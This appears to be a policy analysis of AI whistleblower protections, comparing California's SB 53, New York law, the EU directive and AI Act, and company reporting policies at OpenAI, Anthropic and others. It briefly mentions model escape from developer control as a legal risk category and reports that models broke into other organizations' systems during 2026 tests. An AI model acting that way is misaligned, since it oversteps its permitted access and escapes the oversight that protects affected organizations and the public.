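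The lower threshold for deaths and injuries made more dangers reportable. Opponents had no obvious reason to want this change, so it may have been a concession to the bill's supporters. But the additional test worked against employees. "Specific and substantial danger" closely resembles the standard in federal employment law and in New York, where such a danger is enough on its own. SB 53 also requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk.

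Under the July wording, the engineer in San Francisco could have reported the model's ability to plan cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk if she reasonably believed the attacks could do enough damage. She would have lost that argument, her best one, under the new September wording, because a person would be directing the attacks.

It is only partly clear who asked for these changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September 11 analysis that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and listed the removal of contractors among the results. The list does not expressly mention the new limit on employees, which appears only in the detailed description of the bill. The committee also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print late the week before.

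Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI offered a more specific explanation, telling the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the damage that protected insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener told the outlet soon after the vote that he could not recall the details, and his spokesman would not name the organizations involved. His staff confirmed talks with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which publicly supported the bill. These contacts don't establish that either organization asked for the limits on whistleblowers.

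A year earlier, David Evan Harris had warned the Senate subcommittee about this kind of bargaining, testifying that he had seen lobbyists in Sacramento bring last-minute changes that made well-intentioned wording meaningless. Two of SB 53's early supporters, The Signals Network and the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy, were disappointed with the final whistleblower clauses.

The Senate approved the amended bill on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto.

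### What employees can now report

SB 53's additions to California's Labor Code, which begin at section 1107, took effect on January 1, 2026. They apply to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, and only OpenAI was large enough for the extra duties. The law may also have covered companies that had not disclosed how much computing power they used.

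Employees have different rights depending on their jobs. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. She may report a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The danger must come from one of three sources:

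- expert-level help from a model in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

The definition of a covered employee is unclear. LawAI thinks it could include anyone who works on information security, since model theft is one kind of critical safety incident, or only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophes. A court may have to decide, and until one does, employees near the boundary can't be sure they are protected.

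SB 53 also helps employees its own whistleblower sections do not cover, because section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects them when they report violations of SB 53. The act requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and forbids materially false statements about the framework. An employee who sees her company ignore its framework can now report a breach of state law.

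This second route might protect the engineer. If her company is a large frontier developer and its published framework promises the tests it cut short, she can report the violation to a federal agency whatever her job is. State law thus provides most of the protection for reporting broken safety promises that Luskin wanted in Grassley's bill. But that protection depends on what the company promised, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for tests. Employees have less to report if their company's framework is vague, and smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework.

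William Saunders testified that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. His case is a harder test because such a theft would probably not have threatened 50 lives, so the security flaws would probably not have counted as a catastrophic risk. But a company's framework must describe how it protects its unreleased models from theft, including by insiders. If OpenAI had promised controls it did not have, an employee in Saunders's position could have reported the broken promise.

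A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The last category is oddly narrow, because a company lawyer who investigates complaints may not be a covered employee. If she reports a danger that breaks no law to him, she could be unprotected. LawAI also doubts that members of Congress count as a "federal authority". The law does not protect reports to the press, even in an emergency.

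### The internal channel and the notices

Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and violations. The company must update an employee who uses it every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. This meets part of the second right-to-warn principle, which would also have connected the channel to regulators and an independent organization.

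The channel has weaknesses that an employee might not notice. She may use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded fear could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired her. LawAI points out that the law doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to identify her, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel.

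Companies must also tell employees about their rights. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers to post notices at work and to send every employee a written notice each year. The March and July versions of the bill required only one of the two. Greenberg Traurig refers to notifying all employees, while the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) mentions only covered employees. If only covered employees must be notified, most of the staff may never learn that they can report a violation of SB 53.

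### Remedies

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue in state court. Grassley's bill would require her to complain to the Labor Department first. Both measures use the contributing-factor standard and place the same heavy burden of proof on the employer.

The employee can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force if the company appeals. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

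Commentators disagree about what else she would receive. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, complains that the law does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. LawAI reads SB 53 as extending the Labor Code's existing remedies, which include damages, to the new kinds of report. That reading seems more likely, because the legislature put the new sections in the same code and made their remedies additional to those in other state laws, but an employee may have to litigate the point. Luskin also notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, which Grassley's bill would override, so some employees may never have a judge hear their case.

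The state's own penalty for retaliation is small. The Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per act, whereas other violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million. For a large frontier developer, $10,000 is at most 0.002 percent of a year's revenue, so any real deterrent would have to come from the employee's lawsuit.

SB 53 does not mention threats to an employee's equity either. The San Francisco Public Press read the bill's rule about equity as limiting what a whistleblower could recover if the company's stock fell after her disclosure. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the rule as part of the definition of catastrophic risk, where it excludes a fall in share prices from the $1 billion damage threshold. The rule has no evident bearing on an employee's claim for lost shares.

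### Whether the protection is an illusion

The San Francisco Public Press published its investigation on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its harshest finding was that SB 53 mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt. The one exception was for an employee who accurately predicts a catastrophe, and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that person would need "a crystal ball".

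The finding rests largely on the list of critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm. But the statute uses that list to define which employees may report a catastrophic risk, not what they may report. A covered employee can report the danger itself, and since a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable, she can do so before anyone is hurt. She needs reasonable cause for her belief but does not have to prove that the catastrophe will happen. In November, the outlet asked Wiener whether the law protected reports made before any harm. His answer, "I think it would be before or after," was correct for catastrophic risks.

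Rosenberg's complaint is stronger as a criticism of the threshold. An employee may have excellent evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon but no sensible way to estimate how many people would die. LawAI makes a similar objection and adds that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. The harm must also come from a single incident, which could exclude a model that causes many separate deaths over time.

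The outlet's second finding was that the law leaves out most people who work on AI. This is largely correct for dangers that break no law. Gandhi defended the limit as a compromise. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets.

This defense is weaker than it appears. SB 53 protects disclosures to officials and to people inside the company, who are unlikely to hand a trade secret to a rival. It also exempts employees' reports to the Attorney General from the state's public records law. Neither the July nor the September version would protect an employee who gave the same information to a newspaper. Excluding most employees reduces the number of confidential reports a company might have to answer, including unfounded ones, but it also leaves out people with useful knowledge,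 such as an engineer outside the safety team who discovers a dangerous capability by accident.

Wiener defended the law as a bold new step, the first he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that may break no law. Such protection was new for the AI industry, but railroad workers and New York employees already had it, and as the outlet notes, so did California's health care workers. Wiener said he had no plans to revise the law. The blog post *More on SB 53* objects that California already had strong general protections and that the new ones have harmful side effects.

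### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. The act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the state will rely on its existing whistleblower law, rather than a new one, to protect employees who report safety concerns. That law, section 740, already covered reports of dangers even when no law was broken, so an AI clause would have added little to what employees could report.

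As a result, employees in New York have wider protection than those in California, although only California passed rules specifically for AI whistleblowers. Section 740 covers contractors as well as employees, whatever their role. It sets no minimum number of victims, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. If the engineer worked in the company's New York office, she could report her model's ability to plan cyberattacks even if the company had not promised any tests. However, she would usually have to raise the matter with her employer first, and section 740 would not entitle her to an anonymous channel or monthly updates.

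The RAISE Act should also help whistleblowers indirectly, as SB 53's transparency rules do in California. From 2027 an employee will be able to report that her company concealed an incident the act required it to disclose.

Illinois has had a similar general law since January 2025, which makes a separate AI clause less necessary there than it was in California.

In 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, issued an alert to the AI industry inviting people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, she cited risks to cybersecurity, the economy and safety. The summary lists several laws that her office could enforce, including the RAISE Act once it takes effect, the state's data security law and the federal law against hacking.

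The alert gives New York workers something close to the "clear point of contact" that Saunders had asked Congress for. It created no new rights, so an employee who uses the portal still depends on section 740 if her employer punishes her. The laws on the list also deal mainly with disclosure, data security and hacking. If a worker reports a dangerous model whose developer has broken no law, James may have little power to act. LawAI sees the same problem in California, where the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law.

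### How California's law has worked so far

There is little public evidence about how employees have used SB 53. In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law after about a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By then President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the law's future was uncertain. Criticism continued in March, when the San Francisco radio station KALW broadcast an interview with Winshell titled *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*.

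The Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary of covered employees' reports every year from January 1, 2027, which should provide the first official figures. The summary need not include reports made inside companies or to federal authorities. The number could therefore be low because employees had little to report, preferred another channel, or were afraid to come forward.

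## The European approach: extending a general whistleblower law to AI

The European Union (EU) protects AI whistleblowers through a general law that it adopted years before the OpenAI affair. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people in any industry who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, public health and data protection. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extended the directive to cover breaches of the act itself, so the EU did not need a separate bill like Grassley's or Wiener's.

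EU member states must write a directive's requirements into national law. This directive sets minimum standards, which they may exceed, and they had until December 17, 2021, to comply.

### What the directive protects

The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers, and applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives too if the company might punish them for the report.

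The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers the breach. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules, so exploiting a loophole can count. The worker may also report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to.

Companies with 50 or more workers must have a confidential internal channel for reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. Member states must designate authorities to receive reports, and these authorities have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Member states must also encourage workers to report internally first if the company can fix the problem and the worker sees no risk of retaliation, but workers may go straight to an authority.

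Unlike Grassley's bill and SB 53, the directive sometimes protects a worker who goes to the press. She must meet one of these conditions:

- She has reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
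- She has reasonable grounds to believe that if she went to an authority she would risk retaliation, or that the authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because it was colluding with the company.

Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wrote a guide to the directive for AI employees. They describe the first condition too generously, saying that a worker may go public if she has reported "internally or externally" and the violation remains unaddressed. The directive's wording requires a report to an authority. An engineer whose managers ignored her for three months would still have to approach an authority before she called a newspaper, unless she met one of the other conditions. Koivula and Koch do warn that member states have often made public disclosure a last resort.

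The 2024 right-to-warn letter proposed a similar fallback. The directive adds a deadline for authorities to respond, although people may still disagree about whether the response was appropriate.

### Proof and contracts

The directive makes it easier to begin a retaliation claim than American law does. In the United States, the airline mechanic who reported a safety violation, missed two deadlines and lost his job would have to show that his report contributed to the firing. Under the directive, he would only have to show that he made the report and suffered harm. The court would then presume retaliation, and the airline would have to prove that it fired him on "duly justified grounds".

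His case would not necessarily be easier to win. In the United States, the airline must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. Under the directive, national law determines how strong the employer's proof must be. The airline could also argue that the missed deadlines justified the firing even if his report had annoyed his managers.

On contracts, the European Union's directive goes further than Grassley's bill. A worker who follows its rules doesn't break her NDA, and she isn't liable for revealing trade secrets, if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. No contract can waive these rights, and an agreement to arbitrate future disputes can't limit them. Member states must also penalize anyone who hinders a report or tries to. A company that used its exit agreements to keep staff away from regulators might face a penalty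 in Europe, whereas Grassley's bill provides none.

But the directive gives workers no general right to criticize an employer. It would not have protected much of the criticism that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade, because that criticism did not concern a breach of law.

### Article 87 and its starting date

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, a page in the law firm's guide to AI regulation, reproduces the provision that connects the two laws. Under it, the directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such article. The European Parliament asked for one in its June 2023 amendments.

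The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its provisions took effect in stages. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, had duties under the act from August 2025. Article 87 took effect a year later, on August 2, 2026. During that year, an employee who reported her company for breaking the new rules would have lacked clear protection.

The EU amended the act shortly before that date through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, but did not change Article 87 or its starting date.

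The delay still affects whistleblowers, because a company can't breach a duty that doesn't apply yet. For example, screening job applicants with software is a high-risk use. An employee who finds in early 2027 that this software rejects qualified women could not rely on the postponed rules, but might be able to cite other laws. The duties covering general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, were not postponed.

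National law may also lag behind EU law. Koivula and Koch report that by July 2025 every member state had adopted a law to carry out the directive. But the Commission had found in 2024 that several of these laws covered too few breaches or gave too little protection from retaliation. When the guide appeared, member states had not yet added the AI Act to their whistleblower laws, and Koivula and Koch expected some to do so late. In those countries, an employee might have to persuade a court that Article 87 protects her even though the national statute doesn't mention the act.

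### The AI Office's reporting tool

On November 24, 2025, the AI Office opened an online whistleblowing channel for insiders. The office is the part of the Commission that enforces the act against providers of general-purpose models. The campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech wrote in *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* that it and other organizations had been advocating such a channel for some time. According to Koivula and Koch, the chairs and vice-chairs of the EU's code of practice for model providers had also recommended one.

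The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow their report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

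The AI Office also has a complaints tool for the general public, but it isn't anonymous. It also doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about those duties through a third channel. An individual who wants to tell the AI Office about a dangerous frontier model therefore has to use the whistleblower tool, which is open only to insiders.

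AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the office handles reports. Three staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The office has committed to the directive's deadlines for acknowledging reports and giving feedback. AIWI considers these promises unusually strong for an EU body but says it can't verify whether they are kept in practice. It also discloses that it advised on the channel's policies, so its praise is not fully independent.

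An employer may still guess who made a report if few people had the information, and then the employee needs legal protection. But for more than eight months the office could offer only confidentiality to people who reported breaches of the act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported at the launch that legal protection from retaliation would begin on August 2, 2026. AIWI argued that the directive already applied, because the AI Act is a product safety law and the directive covers product safety. This argument is doubtful, since the directive covers product safety only through the laws listed in its annex. The guide that AIWI's founder co-wrote was more cautious and said that breaches specific to the AI Act were not yet covered.

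A better argument might have been that the directive also covers breaches "relating to the internal market", the EU's common market, which the AI Act is meant to improve. But an employee who relied on either argument would have taken a large risk. She would have been safer if the conduct she reported also broke a law that the directive clearly covered, such as data protection law.

Since August 2026, the directive has protected reports to the AI Office as strongly as reports to national authorities. Koivula and Koch had expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. The directive's text does not favor them, though a badly drafted national law might.

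The office can also act on what it learns. It began enforcing the act on August 2, 2026, and Help Net Security reports possible fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the office can inspect a company's premises and question staff when it investigates a product built on the company's own model. Employees in Europe now have a clear point of contact, which William Saunders had asked Congress for.

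The Commission does not appear to have published figures on the tool's use. Its page for the tool, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gives none. The Commission last updated that page on July 31, 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Member states must send the Commission yearly counts of reports made to their own authorities, if they have central figures, but those counts exclude reports made directly to the AI Office.

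### Dangers that break no EU law

Suppose the engineer from San Francisco worked in her company's Dublin office, under an Irish contract, and discovered the rushed tests in September 2026. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks. If her company's model were in this category, she could reasonably believe that cutting the tests short broke the law, which she could not show in the United States in early 2024. The directive would then protect her if she reported it.

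Saunders's warning about model theft would also qualify, because Koivula and Koch cite inadequate cybersecurity at such a provider as an example of a breach that an employee can report. The employee would not have to show that a theft could kill anyone.

She would be in a weaker position if the company had complied with the act but she still thought the model was dangerous, because the directive protects only reports of breaches. When the Commission launched the tool, it also invited information about "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. An employee could therefore send the AI Office information it had asked for and have no claim under the directive if her employer identified and fired her.

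It is also unclear whether the act covers risks that arise only from a model's internal use, and Koivula and Koch doubt whether employees who report them are protected. The question became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. The AI Office is investigating both companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), and lawyers dispute whether the act covers such incidents.

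An employee who had noticed the weak safeguards beforehand would have faced the same uncertainty. The directive's standard of proof might have helped her, because it requires only reasonable grounds to believe that there was a breach. If lawyers can't agree on what the act covers, a court might well find an engineer's mistaken belief reasonable.

### Employees in California

The AI Office accepts reports from anywhere, but EU law doesn't protect everyone who makes one. AIWI explains that an employee in California can use the reporting tool but gets no EU protection from retaliation. Koivula and Koch think the law protects people who work in the EU, even under a foreign contract, and people outside the EU who have an EU employment contract. An ordinary employee of a San Francisco developer is in neither group, and citizenship makes no difference.

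American law would not protect the engineer in San Francisco either if she sent her test results to the AI Office in Brussels. SB 53 and the 2016 trade-secret immunity don't cover reports to foreign regulators, and California's general whistleblower law doesn't cover breaches of EU law. She could lose her job and face a lawsuit over the documents.

AIWI suggests that such an employee might qualify for the SEC's protection if her information also showed that the company had materially misled its shareholders. She would have to go through a separate procedure with the SEC. AIWI also points out that people outside the United States received 20 percent of the SEC program's awards in 2021. But the AI Office, unlike the SEC, offers no awards to compensate whistleblowers for the risk they take.

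### The United Kingdom

The directive doesn't bind the United Kingdom, which left the EU in January 2020. Workers there rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, another general law. It covers reports of breaches of legal obligations and of dangers to anyone's health or safety, as long as the worker reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest. An engineer at Google DeepMind's London headquarters might therefore have a claim if she lost her job for reporting a dangerous model, even if no law required the company to test it. If she reported outside the company, her most straightforward route to protection would be a regulator that the government had designated to receive reports on that subject.

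## The case for company policies and against new statutes

The Information reports that AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that trade secrets could leak. But by January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published policies that invite employees to report dangers and promise not to punish them for doing so.

The industry's position has varied from bill to bill. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, most AI companies opposed SB 1047. Anthropic eventually backed it but criticized its whistleblower clauses in its letter of support. No individual AI company openly opposed SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it, but the Consumer Technology Association and other trade groups opposed it.

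Both bills also regulated developers in other ways, so their opponents did not necessarily object to the whistleblower clauses. But some did, in letters that the San Francisco Public Press obtained, and Wiener narrowed SB 53 before it passed. The industry's view of Grassley's bill is harder to determine. No AI developer signed the June 2025 letter supporting it, but that does not show that developers opposed it.

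### Existing law and the word "danger"

One argument against new statutes is that general employment law already protects AI workers. The blog post *More on SB 53* made this argument about California. Two supporters of new laws, Karl Koch of AIWI and Iskander Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that existing laws not written for AI might protect people who work on it.

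This argument is stronger now than it was in 2024, because more laws apply to AI developers. An engineer in California can report a violation of SB 53 under the state's general whistleblower law, and one in Dublin can report a breach of the AI Act. If legislators keep adding rules for developers, general whistleblower laws will cover more reports without being amended. But a general law that covers only violations still won't protect someone who reports a danger that no rule covers. The argument also fits the position of people who favor regulating AI better than that of a trade group that opposed SB 53 altogether.

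Another objection to protecting reports of dangers that break no law is that people who build AI often disagree about what is dangerous. OpenAI (2026) makes a related point in its policy on raising concerns, which asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." Under a broad statute, an employee who lost an argument about a launch could report the launch as a danger. If the company later fired her for poor work, it might have to prove to a jury that it would have fired her even if she had not reported the launch.

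Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the "substantial and specific danger" test for decades. The test excludes policy disagreements, which answers much of the objection. But the case law concerns civil servants, whose warnings tend to be about familiar hazards. The Merit Systems Protection Board can estimate how likely accidents are in an understaffed park, for example, while a jury in an AI case might have to judge the likelihood of something that has never happened and that experts dispute.

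Employers also have reason to worry about disputes over motive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company policy lets the company judge whether it retaliated, while a statute would leave that to an agency or a court, which would also give an employer the chance to clear its name.

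### Trade secrets and security

In a statement accompanying its policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It says that because its technology matters to national security, its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures".

The national security argument is strongest when the report is about security. An employee who reported flaws like those William Saunders described would have to explain how someone could steal the model, and sending that explanation to a poorly secured office could help a spy. Grassley's bill would protect her whether she wrote to a well-defended agency or to any of the 535 members of Congress. This risk is a better argument for a short list of secure recipients than for having no statute, because leaving the flaw unreported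 is also dangerous.

OpenAI's exception for protected disclosures depends on the law. Suppose the San Francisco engineer worked at OpenAI and wanted to send a federal agency test results that contained trade secrets. OpenAI's policy would allow her to contact the agency. But if the danger broke no law, the 2016 trade-secret immunity would not cover her, and her confidentiality agreement might still forbid her to attach the results. OpenAI's policy does not settle whether she may attach them, but a statute could.

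### Why companies prefer internal reports

OpenAI says that safety concerns are often best discussed during ordinary research and product launches, because evaluating them is a "high context endeavor". This is reasonable, since colleagues who ran a test know its weaknesses and can change a launch plan the same day, while an official might need weeks to understand what the test measured.

Some of the best evidence for internal reporting is cited by AIWI, which also campaigns for whistleblower laws. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call to AI leaders, cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. A third of the companies that had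 lost money through misconduct uncovered more than 80 percent of the damage through their whistleblowing channels.

Neither finding proves that internal channels prevent harm, because well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. Both also mainly concern misconduct that a company would recognize as such once it knew the facts. But a company may know all of its model's test results and still disagree with an employee who finds them alarming.

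Reporting internally can also be risky. According to AIWI, three-quarters of 2021 SEC award recipients had first tried to solve the problem inside their organizations. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. That figure doesn't measure the chance of retaliation after an internal report, since most people start with one. It may also be high because an employer can't easily punish a report it doesn't know about. The National Whistleblower Center generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest.

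The law can add to the risk that employees go to regulators before their managers. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation doesn't protect people who report only inside the company. A careful lawyer might therefore tell a client with a securities complaint to contact the SEC before telling her manager. An employer who wants to hear about problems first has reason to support a statute that protects internal reports, as both SB 53 and Grassley's bill do. Koch made a similar argument, telling Transformer that when countries pass whistleblower laws, companies often improve their internal reporting channels, so senior managers learn of problems earlier.

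### OpenAI's policies of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Under the three-page policy (OpenAI, 2024), officers, employees and the company's extended workforce could report concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the anonymous Integrity Line. They could also report to any government agency that enforces laws.

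The policy handled safety poorly. It listed AI safety as a subject for reports, but covered only violations of law or company policy. If an employee objected to a product launch that violated neither, OpenAI would refer the concern to the team responsible for the subject, so the engineer's complaint about rushed tests might have gone to the people who had rushed them.

The January 12, 2026, version of OpenAI's policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. It gives gaps in launch processes as an example. This category is much broader than the "danger" in Grassley's bill, so OpenAI evidently believes it can handle reports about loosely defined risks. But under its own policy, OpenAI also controls what happens after a report, which it could not do in court.

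OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. For a report of misconduct, it assigns an investigator and aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts and may take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. Under the policy, this process is meant to check whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. An employee could be correct about a danger and still be told that the right people had considered it.

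Several other details could matter to someone deciding whether to report:

- The main text covers people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it. Only the appendix for the European Union mentions former employees, so someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position after he resigned in San Francisco would not clearly qualify.
- The 2024 policy forbade staff to try to identify an anonymous reporter. The main text of the 2026 policy has no such ban, although OpenAI says that it has no access to metadata that would reveal who used the Integrity Line.
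- The policy promises that employees may go to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling OpenAI first. It treats unauthorized leaks to the media as misconduct.
- Like Koivula and Koch's guide, the EU appendix wrongly suggests that a failed internal report can be enough to protect an employee who then goes to the press.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy and judged that the company had at least partly adopted eight. It also found that the new policy doesn't promise the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice. OpenAI goes further than SB 53 by letting all its staff use the anonymous channel, which the law requires only for covered employees.

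AIWI's most serious criticism is that employees normally can't enforce company policies in court. With a policy like OpenAI's, the engineer's company would have promised her more protection than SB 53 gives most employees, but she might still have no legal claim if it fired her.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risk. Other misconduct falls under policies the company had not made public. According to AIWI, the published policy is written for employees and board members but seems to include research partners and outside evaluators. They can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern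 him.

Reports that the company is breaking the framework go to that officer, who understands it but is also an executive responsible for it. Anthropic says the law protects people who report such breaches internally from retaliation, but AIWI could not identify the legal basis for this and planned to ask.

A policy tied to a framework also protects less when the company weakens the framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause development unilaterally if they neared certain danger thresholds. An employee who saw her company continue past such a point might once have reported a broken commitment, but after the change she might have only a disagreement with management.

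The other three companies have published less. Google's code of conduct, which also applies to Google DeepMind, lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and its extended workforce. Google gave more detail about its whistleblowing policy in its answers to the institute's survey, but it has not published a policy for DeepMind.

Meta's code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that isn't public. Meta told the institute that it was also writing a procedure for reporting AI risks, with an option to report anonymously. The procedure would cover breaches of Meta's safety framework and "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, which is the test in SB 53. All reports would reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an employee worried about a decision by either of them would have reason to hesitate before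 reporting it.

xAI has a private policy. In the institute's 2025 survey, the reason it gave for not publishing the policy was that it applies only to xAI employees. That reason would apply to almost any company's policy, including the two that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish. xAI has also said that employees may tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". A model that might help someone plan an attack next year would probably not count as an imminent threat.

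| Company | Who may report | To whom | What outsiders can read | Index score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Responsible Scaling Officer or president | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Employees and extended workforce | Channels in Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Anyone who works for it or provides services to it | Managers, several departments, Integrity Line or outside authorities | Full policy | 5.4 |
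| Meta | Employees, under the planned AI procedure | Internal channels leading to the Chief AI Officer | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | Employees | Unpublished internal channels, or government agencies for imminent threats | A short public statement | 1.0 |

### What the index scores measure

The scores in the table come from the July 2026 index. The Future of Life Institute rated each policy on 29 points, using published documents and the companies' own survey answers. It gave zero wherever it had no information, so a low score may mean that a policy is bad or that the company has not disclosed it.

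The small differences among the top three mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, but according to OpenAI's policy, the company can communicate with anonymous reporters through its Integrity Line. Full marks on that point would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's.

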